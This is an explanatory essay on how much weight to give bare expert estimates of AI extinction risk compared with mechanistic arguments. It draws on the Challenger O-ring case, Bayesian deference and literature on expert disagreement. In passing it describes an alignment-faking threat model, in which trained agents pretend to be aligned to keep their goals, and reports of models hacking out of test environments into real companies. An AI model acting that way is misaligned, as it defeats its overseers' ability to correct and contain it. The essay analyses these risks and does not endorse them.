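# How Much Weight Unexplained Expert Risk Estimates Deserve Compared with Mechanistic Arguments

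## What is the difference between a bare risk estimate and a mechanistic argument?

A bare risk estimate is a probability given without the evidence, model or reasoning behind it. A mechanistic argument sets out the causal steps by which a harm would occur or be prevented. Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) now often give bare estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone, and people who know less than they do have to decide how much to change their own views in response. The problem is older than AI, and one of the best-documented cases comes from the Space Shuttle.

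### The odds of losing a shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's 1986 report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the odds of such a loss by people at NASA, the US space agency. The estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

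The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was far closer to the truth than 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two vehicles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or about one loss per 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of exactly two losses would have been about 24%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

But nobody could have known that from the numbers on the morning of the launch. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and more than 99.9% if it is 1 in 100,000, so that record gave little reason to prefer either estimate. Someone who heard only the two figures would have learned that people inside NASA disagreed by a factor of a thousand, and that at least one group was therefore badly wrong, but not which part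 of the vehicle worried the engineers or whether some flights were more dangerous than others.

The story of the seals fills that gap. NASA built each of the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. On earlier flights, hot gas had passed through holes in the putty in front of the rings and eaten into the rubber ("erosion"), and some had leaked past the rings altogether ("blow-by"). The design allowed for neither. The damage also varied between flights and between joints, and nobody understood why. Feynman inferred that if unknown conditions controlled the damage, some flight would eventually meet conditions that caused much more of it. On the morning of Challenger's last launch, that condition was cold, which stiffens rubber. Unlike the bare figure "1 in 100", this account gives people a reason to ask for the damage records and to hold the launch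 until engineers fix the joint.

NASA's officials also had a mechanistic argument, and theirs was reassuring. In an experiment, a ring had failed only once someone cut into it to a depth of one full radius. Erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of the radius, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". They also had a mathematical model, which used reasonable physics to calculate how much heat the gas delivered to the ring, but then assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of that heat, an exponent fitted to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice the fitted value and others were half. Feynman observed that, for this reason alone, erosion of twice the predicted depth was quite possible, which would turn a third of the radius into two thirds. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, and blow-by had shown that a ring could fail without eroding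 through. A causal story can be wrong, as this one was, but unlike a lone number, it has steps that an outsider can examine to find the weak one.

The estimates also didn't divide neatly between engineers and managers. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, managers said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Feynman gave his own estimate and showed how he reached it. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Since the engineers had fixed many of the early faults, he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds is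 one in 500 missions for each engine. A reader who thinks three is a better guess than one, because the second half had brought three failures, can substitute it and get about 1 in 170. Readers can't adjust the managers' 1 in 100,000 in this way, because the managers didn't show how they reached it.

### Some terms

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of one in six that a die will land on six should regard a bet on six at odds of 5 to 1 as fair. Two people can hold different credences about the same event, as the managers and engineers did, because they have different information or interpret it differently.

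*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about 20 of them. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, so a single forecast of human extinction is not enough to judge whether the forecaster is calibrated.

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and squares it. The logarithmic score takes the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever did happen, and uses the negative of its logarithm as a penalty. Low scores are good under both. The choice between them matters a great deal for rare disasters, as the shuttle's 135 flights illustrate:

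| Forecast for every flight | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0146 | 0.078 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0148 | 0.171 |

The result is close to a tie under the Brier score, because there were only two misses and the penalty for each is at most 1, however confident the forecaster was. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it is much larger for a forecaster who thought a loss practically impossible.

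A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to set a starting probability for a new one. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, looked at all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets, nearly 2,900, and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. The shuttle carried two such rockets, which doubles the risk. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. People often argue over reference classes because any new case differs from the old ones in some respect, and somebody has to decide whether the difference matters.

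A *threat model* states explicitly who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what would have to fail for it to happen. In a threat model for a burglary, a thief might use a ladder to reach an upstairs window on a night when the lock is broken and the alarm is off. In the one for the space shuttle Challenger, hot gas got past the putty and then the O-rings.

### From a lone number to a full model

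A bare estimate and a mechanistic argument differ in degree. An engineer can give only the number "1 in 100", add a reason such as "because the seals keep eroding", or write out each step from ignition to the loss of the vehicle, with a probability for each.

Public estimates of AI risk fall all along this scale. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several near the bare end. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure shows a weakness of numbers on their own. Things could go really badly without anyone going extinct, so a reader who concludes that Amodei is more pessimistic than Hinton may be comparing answers to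 different questions.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and now sits on its board, gives more of a mechanism. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he sees a 1 in 3 chance that, if nothing slows down, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, and that he describes a concrete scenario. His number doesn't cover whether such a system would do so. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the most mechanistic of these examples. It is a long report that assigns a probability to each premise of an argument for catastrophe.

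### Evan Hubinger's 10%

An estimate made in September 2026 brought this subject to wide public attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was right, and put his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%.

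He gave some reasons in two posts, which Fox Business quotes in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said this was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. He judged the risk from present models to be low. Anthropic's August safety report also found a low risk of catastrophe from AI that does research autonomously, but with less confidence than before, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

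So the posts name a source of danger and a missing safeguard, but don't explain how these would lead to extinction. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduces a BBC report, which remarked that Hubinger had not spelled out how AI systems would wipe people out. His colleague Samuel Marks added some evidence the same week. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Marks wrote that researchers have only methods that nudge AI systems toward better behavior, and that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. This evidence supports the claim that control is imperfect, but gives much less support to the claim that AI could cause extinction.

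Hubinger's fullest reasons were ten months old by then. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay of November 2025, he set out three threat models that he had first presented in early 2024, each with a probability of proving catastrophic:

- A model might become misaligned just from pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. He had given this 5–10% and had since cut it to 1–5%, because larger models had gone on behaving like predictors.
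- Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, might bring out a misaligned "persona" by accident. He had given this 10–15%. Developers had already met mild versions, but ones that were easy to detect.
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world might create misaligned agents. He had given this 20–25%, and it still worried him most.

Hubinger explained the last of these step by step. Companies can make money from AI that can handle long tasks, such as running a business for years. Training on such tasks rewards gathering resources and power. Enough of this training produces an agent with stable long-term goals. Most such agents would want to pretend to be aligned during training so that they could keep their goals until release. Once an agent is pretending successfully, training no longer corrects its goals, and they can change in any direction.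 Hubinger said in the essay that developers had not yet really encountered this problem because they still did little training of this kind.

That is a mechanistic argument, and a critic can attack any link in it, but it doesn't yield the 10%. If the three threat models are independent, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic is between 29% and 39%, using the revised figure for pre-training. Estimating the chance that everyone dies by 2036 requires two more probabilities, one for how often such a catastrophe kills everyone and one for how soon it comes, and the essay gives neither. Independence is also doubtful, since a lab that is careless about one of these problems is probably careless about the others. Hubinger may well have thought about all this, but the figure of "above 10%" remains a bare estimate, even though the essay also contains a good argument.

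When an expert gives a risk estimate without the reasoning behind it, listeners supply their own. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport guessed that Hubinger was likely referring to the kind of system behind that summer's hacking incidents. In such a system, a program repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer, with hacking tools, few safety checks and no supervision for days. Newport's remedy was to stop building that kind of system. This may not address Hubinger's worry, because Hubinger had called the risk from present models low and was afraid of what they might turn into. Newport did address that worry when he doubted that such programs could ever become superintelligent on their own.

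Listeners also interpret the number differently. Axios suggested that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that Hubinger had given a personal estimate, which is neither a company forecast nor a measurement.

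### Three attitudes

People who must act on a bare risk estimate mostly take one of three attitudes. Some defer to the best-qualified people, because an expert's judgment can draw on more than the expert is able to write down (though at NASA this would have meant first choosing between Marshall, Rocketdyne and the managers). Others give weight only to stated reasons. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) comes close to this view in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he took the greater worry of many very intelligent people as a reason to think the question through for himself. A third group would use numbers only where a track record or a model supports them, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued about AI policy. Gold (2026) took the same position in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a reply to Hubinger,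 arguing that the public takes "10%" for an expert finding even though no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

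## What can a probability tell you when no reasons come with it?

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, then hears an expert say 10% without giving reasons. The listener still doesn't know how the catastrophe would happen, but the estimate is evidence of a higher risk because the expert knows the field. The strength of that evidence depends on how often experts give high estimates when the risk is low.

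### The report as evidence

Bayes' rule makes this exact, and it is simplest to apply using odds. The listener's 1% is odds of 1 to 99. To take account of new evidence, the listener multiplies those odds by the evidence's *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The expert's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which is 11 times the listener's odds. So a listener who adopts the expert's figure is assuming a likelihood ratio of 11, meaning that this expert would be 11 times as likely to say "10%" in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

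| Likelihood ratio of the expert's "10%" | Credence of a listener who started at 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 100 | 50% |

If the expert would have said 10% whatever the truth, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 1%. If "10%" is shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios suggested, even a sincere expert might say it about any new technology, dangerous or harmless. Less extreme cases are probably more common. Researchers often go into AI safety because they are already worried. Suppose such a researcher would say "10%" four times in five if a catastrophe were coming, and two times in five if it were not. The ratio is then 2, and the listener should move to about 2%. Those frequencies are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but anyone who changes their mind on hearing a number is relying on some guess about them.

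Who gives the number also matters. At NASA in 1986, a manager's "1 in 100" would probably have been stronger evidence than an engineer's, because a manager would have been very unlikely to say it without having heard alarming news.

A known bias does little harm. If an expert always triples their real estimate, the listener can divide by three. Errors that the listener can't predict do more harm because the listener can't correct for them.

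The ratio can also be higher than 11, in which case the listener should end up more worried than the expert. Suppose both started at odds of 1 to 891, or about 0.1%. The listener found evidence worth 9 to 1 and reached 1%, while the expert found evidence worth 99 to 1 and reached 10%. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, the listener should multiply the starting odds by both 9 and 99, which gives even odds, or 50%. But if the expert's evidence already included everything the listener had, the right answer is 10%. The listener can't tell which case applies from the expert's 10% alone.

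Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that an expert's judgment counts as evidence only if experts are reliable, and that under uncertainty they often do no better than novices or chance. He cites studies in which specialists showed the same biases as beginners. Real estate agents, for example, anchored their estimates to an initial figure, just as students did. He asks whether anyone would trust a watch that is right 55% of the time. A source that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 55% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 55 to 45, or about 1.2. Its "yes" would raise a listener's probability from 1% to 1.2%, so it is very weak evidence but still some. An estate agent who anchors may also know far more than a student about what houses sell for. Mizrahi's evidence is a good reason to ask for proof that experts are reliable, but it doesn't justify ignoring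 them.

In practice, hardly anyone could do the full calculation, also. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) gives the example of a weather app that reports a 30% chance of a hurricane in London on Thursday. To apply Bayes' rule, a Londoner would need a prior credence in the hurricane and a view of how likely the app was to report exactly 30% if a hurricane was coming and if one wasn't. Most Londoners have never thought about either. The answer would also depend heavily on their uninformed prior, and the 30% would affect it only through their guesses about when the app would report that figure.

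The usual shortcut is to defer, which means adopting the expert's number as one's own:

P(H | expert says x) = x

Here H is the claim and x is whatever probability the expert gives it. This makes sense if the expert is calibrated. Roussos points out that people who defer to an uncalibrated expert treat that expert as calibrated, and that this may still be better than relying on their own guess. But he notes that calibration doesn't help with events that happen only once, and that deferring fails when two experts disagree, since nobody can adopt both numbers; both problems apply to estimates of extinction from AI.

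### Information and judgment

Listeners may defer to someone who has more information, or to someone who is better at judging what the information means. The philosopher Ned Hall drew this distinction in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004) while discussing objective probability. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) applies it to a weather forecaster. A drunk forecaster with all the data has good information but poor judgment. A sober forecaster with good judgment may still lack a crucial fact, such as that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds.

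In the cloud-seeding case, the listener shouldn't copy the forecaster's 5% chance of rain. The listener should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga uses the word "expert" for an adviser whose number the listener simply copies, and "guru" for one whose judgment the listener applies to extra information. If P stands for the listener's probabilities, P′ for the adviser's and X for the listener's extra information, then:

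- Expert: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)
- Guru: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

A bare estimate gives only P′(H), which is enough for a listener who treats the adviser as an expert but not for one who treats the adviser as a guru. Suppose the forecaster thinks that seeding multiplies the odds of rain by ten. Learning that seeding had taken place would raise her estimate from 5% to about 34%, but the listener can't work that out from the 5% without asking her another question.

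Outsiders who hear a risk estimate from an employee of an AI company are in much the same position. The employee may know about unreleased models, which is a good reason to trust their information about what AI can do, but a weaker reason to trust their judgment about how governments would respond to a disaster. A listener who knows a lot about governments also can't tell from a bare number whether the employee has already taken the same facts into account.

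Elga thinks people should rarely defer completely to an adviser. He would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude she was crazy. Listeners also can't be certain they have picked a good adviser.

### What full deference requires

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why full deference can't be defined as copying all of an expert's opinions when the expert is modest, meaning unsure whether their own opinions are the ones to trust. Suppose Alice has the best-founded opinions on some subject but doesn't know it. A listener who learns that hers are the best knows something Alice doesn't, and would lose that knowledge by copying everything she believes, including her doubts about herself.

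One popular fix is to adopt the opinions Alice would have if she too learned that her opinions were the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues use the example of an adviser who is always wrong to show that this rule is too weak. Either *a* or *b* is true, and the listener gives each a 50% chance. The adviser gives only a 20% chance to whichever is true. The listener still counts as deferring under the revised rule, because the adviser would get the right answer if told that their own opinions were the expert ones. But the adviser would lose every bet they placed for the listener.

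Their own condition, which they call Total Trust, applies to every quantity X and every threshold t:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, and E_π is the listener's estimate. If a fully deferring listener learns that the expert's estimate is at least some value, the listener's own estimate must become at least that high. For example, a listener who learns that the expert's probability is at least 10% will end up at 10% or more. Likewise, a listener who learns that it is at most 10% will end up at 10% or less.

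Dorst and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to the listener always preferring to let the expert decide for them. It is also equivalent to the listener expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than their own under every reasonable scoring rule. Expecting greater accuracy under just one rule is not enough. In one of their examples, the listener expects the expert to have a better Brier score on every proposition, but should be only 80% confident of a claim on hearing that the expert is at least 90% confident of it.

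A listener who starts at 1% and fully defers must therefore multiply their odds by at least 11 on learning that the expert's figure is at least 10%. If the listener is already sure that the figure will be at least 5%, hearing that confirmed adds no information, so full deference requires them to be at 5% or higher before the expert speaks. Someone who is sure of this and stays at 1% may have good reasons, but isn't fully deferring.

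On a single question, a listener can fully trust a forecaster and still believe a different number from the one given. Suppose a cautious forecaster only ever says 70% or 30%, and it rains on 90% of the days given 70% and on 10% of the days given 30%. A listener who would otherwise say 50% every day should let this forecaster decide whether to take an umbrella. But a listener who knows the record should believe 90% on hearing "70%".

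### When the listener also has the argument

According to a well-known argument, once listeners have an expert's reasons, the expert's opinion should stop mattering to them. The argument treats the opinion as the end of a causal chain:

truth → argument → expert's belief

If a rocket's seals are failing, they leave eroded rubber behind. The eroded rubber gives engineers an argument for worry, and the argument makes them worry. A person who hears only that an engineer is worried has to reason backward, first to the likely existence of some good argument, and then to a fault in the rocket. A person who has already seen the argument can skip the first of those steps, so the engineer's worry adds nothing:

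P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

Statisticians say that the argument *screens off* the expert's belief. Suppose 1% of engines have a certain flaw, and a test is positive for 55% of flawed engines and 5% of sound ones. A positive result is then 11-to-1 evidence of the flaw. An expert who sees only the test result says "10%" if it is positive and "0.5%" if it is negative. A listener who hears only "10%" can infer that the test was positive, and should agree. A listener who has already seen the positive result and reached 10% should stay there. Treating the expert's opinion as another 11-to-1 piece of evidence would count the same test twice and raise that listener's estimate to 55%.

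The expert's opinion may also be much weaker evidence than the result behind it. If the expert misreads one result in five, hearing "10%" has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 for seeing the positive result directly. Hearing the expert's estimate then raises the listener's probability to only 2.3%.

But this assumes the listener can judge the argument. Suppose the listener also misreads one result in five, while the expert misreads only one in twenty. The listener reads the result as positive and moves to 2.3%. If the expert then says it is positive too, the listener should move to about 8%, provided their mistakes are independent. Listeners are often in this position with arguments about AI. A layperson can follow Evan Hubinger's claim that most agents with stable long-term goals would pretend to be aligned during training, but may have no idea how plausible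 it is. His number helps such a reader because it shows how confident someone with relevant experience is in the whole argument.

The expert must also have stated the whole argument, and experts seldom do. Some of their knowledge comes from years of experience and is hard to put into words, and they may leave out counterarguments they have considered. The listener can then use the number to infer something about what is missing. Suppose the expert shows the listener the positive engine test but says "30%". If the listener trusts the expert's reasoning and knows that the expert also started from 1%, the listener can work out that the expert has further evidence worth about 3.9 to 1. If the expert had said "2%" instead, the listener could infer that the expert knew something reassuring.

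Readers can do a rough version of this by comparing Hubinger's 10% estimate with the 29% to 39% chance of catastrophe that his essay implies if its threat models are independent. If his views hadn't changed in between, and he had no other route to extinction in mind, he must think that at least a quarter to a third of such catastrophes would kill everyone within the decade. The estimate therefore adds to the essay by giving readers a rough idea of what he believes about the step from catastrophe to extinction, but not why he believes it.

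### Reaching agreement by trading numbers

In theory, experts could often do without reasons altogether if they kept exchanging estimates. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners share the same starting probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their estimates must be equal. This holds even if neither has any idea what evidence the other has. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such reasoners can reach this agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates.

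A probability can convey evidence even when no reasons come with it. This example is adapted from one that Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) uses for another purpose. A risk depends on two facts, each as likely to be true as false. The first adds two thirds to the risk if it is true, and the second adds one third. Alice knows only whether the first fact is true, and Bob knows only whether the second is. Alice says 83% if the first fact is true and 17% if it is false, so when Bob hears "83%", he knows that the first fact is true. If he also knows that the second is true, he replies "100%", and Alice then knows everything he does, although neither has given a reason.

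Aaronson's main question was how long such conversations take when people know much more. He proved that Alice and Bob need at most 1/(δε²) messages to agree to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For example, they need at most 64 messages to agree to within 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 75%, however much they know. Each announcement that leaves more than a δ chance of a disagreement larger than ε also raises the average square of an estimate by more than δε². That average can't exceed 1, because estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the process has to stop.

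People don't behave like this. Aaronson imagines Bob giving a 5% chance that anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replying that she thinks it is 90%. If they were ideal reasoners, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but hardly anyone starts an argument expecting that. Real people may be dishonest, or bad at the calculations, or may have started from different probabilities before they saw any evidence. Aaronson concludes that the length of the conversation is not the main obstacle, and that the different starting points deserve more attention. They also matter for unexplained estimates, because a listener who doesn't know where an expert started can't tell how much of a "10%" comes from evidence. A number posted on X is also a single message, and the person who posted it may never reply to anyone else's.

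Even ideal reasoners can agree on an answer that is much worse than the one they could have reached. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, shows one to Alice and the other to Bob, and asks both whether the coins match. Alice sees heads. Bob's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she says 50%, and Bob says 50% for the same reason. Each would have said 50% whichever side they saw, so neither learns anything about the other's coin. They agree at once, and repeating their estimates would never change them. They are also perfectly calibrated, because over many rounds the coins match half the time. Yet their two observations together determine the answer, and Bob would know it if Alice told him she saw heads.

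Each "50%" has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, as did the estimate from the expert who would have said 10% whatever the truth. But Alice's evidence is valuable, because combining it with Bob's settles the question. Real risks can have the same structure. For example, an engineer might know that rubber seals fail in the cold but not have seen the weather forecast, while a colleague has seen the forecast but knows nothing about rubber. Both might think a launch is fairly safe, and trading those estimates might not change either person's mind.

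Agreement can bring accuracy when the evidence meets a condition that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls "rectangle substitutes", which roughly means that each person's evidence adds less when the other's is already available. Two people whose evidence meets this condition can use a version of Aaronson's procedure to get close to the answer that their pooled evidence supports. The coins break the condition as badly as possible, because neither coin is any use without the other, but both together settle the answer.

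The loss can also grow quickly as problems become more complicated. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers people who must choose an action together but trade only their current opinions about which action is best. The value of the agreement they reach can fall exponentially with the amount of information they would need to exchange to solve the problem properly. Suppose that Alice and Bob see ten pairs of coins instead of one, and win a prize only if they say correctly which pairs match. If Alice read out her ten coins, Bob would know the answer. If they trade only best guesses, they have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, because all 1,024 possible answers look equally good to both of them.

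## Should an expert's number outweigh your own reading of the argument?

Suppose a reader works through Evan Hubinger's argument about agents trained on long tasks, doubts one of the steps, and puts the chance of extinction at 1%. Hubinger puts it above 10%. The reader has to decide how much weight to give each estimate.

### The case for modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) argues that people should believe roughly what an idealized consensus of experts would believe, and give their own conviction no more weight than the opinion of one other equally qualified person.

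His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they noticed about one tree, but Adam still says there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice says 40%. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the two are equally reliable, so he should say 60%. If they disagreed about 10,000 trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning toward either of them. Adam knows everything that Oliver knows, and his opinion isn't more accurate because it is his own, so he should say 60% too.

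Lewis argues that Adam shouldn't move back from 60% toward 80% because he has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't. His reason is that Adam already took the leaves into account when he arrived at 80%, so he would be counting them twice.

If people's errors are independent, the average of 10 guesses is about three times as accurate as a single guess, and the average of 100 is ten times as accurate. If the other person is better informed, the compromise should be closer to their estimate. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, and someone who can read the clock learns nothing more by checking the sundial.

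He concedes that simple averaging sometimes fails. Suppose two people each see a different one of two coins land heads, and each gives a 50% chance that both coins are heads. On hearing the other's estimate, each can work out that the other coin is heads too, because someone who had seen tails would have said 0%. Both should then move to 100%, even though the average of their estimates is 50%.

Lewis recommends finding the relevant experts, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. A student who has just started economics may think there is a decisive argument against the minimum wage: employers will fire anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. But Lewis cites a poll of 38 economists who were fairly evenly divided on whether the minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. The economists all know the student's argument,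 so they probably also know something the student doesn't. Anyone who dismisses experts as biased has to explain why their own judgment is less biased. People who think they have evidence the experts missed can show it to them and see whether it changes the experts' minds.

### Does modesty defeat itself?

If people should defer to experts, they should presumably also defer about how to respond to disagreement. Lewis admits that only a minority of the philosophers who study the question hold views like his. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, works through what happens next. Connie is 99% confident that people should compromise with their equals. Steadman, her equal, is just as confident that they should stick to their own judgment. Connie follows her rule and drops to 50%. But she now thinks there is an even chance that she shouldn't have moved, so she goes halfway back,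 to about 75%. That makes her more confident in compromise again, so she drops to about 62%, and so on. If she had started with complete confidence, she would eventually settle at the value of *c* that satisfies this equation:

c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 1

The answer is two thirds. Christensen finds even this stable result odd, because the more confident Connie is in her rule, the more the rule lowers that confidence.

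Lewis points out that milder forms of modesty have the same problem. Ignoring disagreement altogether avoids it, but then someone who thinks the garbage collectors come on Thursday should learn nothing from seeing all the neighbors' bins out on Tuesday. He accepts what he calls an inelegant exception, which is to be modest about everything except modesty. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, thinks this exception may not be needed, because it can be rational to go on believing modestly while doubting that this is the rational way to believe. The puzzle is real for philosophers, but it gives a listener little reason to ignore experts on AI.

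Another objection is that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. Lewis answers that people can keep two credences, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered". His example is the economist Scott Sumner, who develops and argues for his own models but thinks an economist who became dictator should follow the consensus. Lewis admits that few people may be able to spend a career on an idea they expect to be wrong.

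I think the harder problem for Lewis is finding the right experts.

In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. An outsider needed some knowledge of the subject to know whom to ask. As a compromise for such cases, Lewis suggests that people work out for themselves which considerations matter and how they connect, but let experts decide how much weight each one gets. For AI, that would mean building a threat model and asking specialists about each step, and a single unexplained estimate of extinction risk doesn't provide those answers.

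### Authority or adviser

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further than Lewis. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she argues that an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons rather than adding to them. She compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry. This reverses the screening off described in the previous section, where having the argument made the expert's opinion redundant.

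Her best argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and an invented example shows how it works. An expert answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a listener answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. A listener who always follows the expert gets 90 right, while one who sides with themselves in a random half of the disagreements gets 80.

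But listeners can be selective about when they overrule an expert. Suppose this listener does so only five times, when the expert seems to have made a blatant mistake, and is right four times. The listener then gets 93 right, more than the expert. Overruling an expert improves accuracy if the listener is right more than half the times they do it. Lewis doubts that many people manage this. He thinks even people with a reputation for good contrarian judgment are right more often than chance, but still wrong more often than right.

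In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) objects that Zagzebski's rule leaves people no way to reject even an outrageous claim. Suppose a churchgoer regards a pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. Under Zagzebski's rule, nothing the churchgoer knows about men and women counts against the claim. Lackey adds that a white supremacist could satisfy Zagzebski's test for trusting an authority, because the white supremacist community has shaped the judgment its members would use to assess it.

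Lackey therefore treats experts as advisers, whose opinions people consider alongside their other evidence. But in *To preempt or not to preempt*, she argues that people shouldn't always add an authority's reasons to their own, or always replace their own with them. Hexsel defends a weaker version of Zagzebski's view, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. In practice, people then need a way to recognize those cases.

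### When a novice can see a mistake

Listeners have the best chance of correcting an expert when the mistake is in the logic. Someone with no training in rocket engineering could doubt NASA's "safety factor of three" after learning that the design did not allow for any erosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the case that AI could kill everyone. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a small team with little computing power could create an AI that would rapidly improve itself and transform the world. One of his reasons was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, pointed out that computing power might still be the main obstacle even if a fairly short program could match a human mind. A reader can follow that objection without being able to design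 an AI system.

Finding a bad step in an argument removes only the support that step provided. Experts may have other reasons for the same conclusion, and someone who has only their number can't tell how much it depended on the bad step.

Experts may also have held their conclusions before they became experts. Lewis notes that most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists. Believers are probably more likely to choose that specialty, so he mostly discounts the specialists' agreement. People who already worry about AI may likewise be more likely to study its risks, and Garfinkel warns that this could make their average estimate too high. Surveys can have a similar problem. At AI companies, selection could work the other way, because the most worried people may refuse to join or, like Jacob Coxon, resign.

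*Ingroup deference* proposes allowing for this by looking at how a group came to hold its unusual beliefs. Outsiders have reason to move toward the group's views if its members started with ordinary views and changed their minds after doing research, but the members' agreement is much weaker evidence if they held unusual views from the beginning. So a researcher who used to dismiss AI risk and now says 10% should usually move a listener more than one who has always said 10%.

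### What a novice can check

People who can't judge an argument can still check the person making it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares them to jurors who didn't see a crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how well that witness sees. He also imagines someone with their eyes closed, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. If the listener opens their eyes and sees that the stranger is blindfolded, they should stop believing the descriptions.

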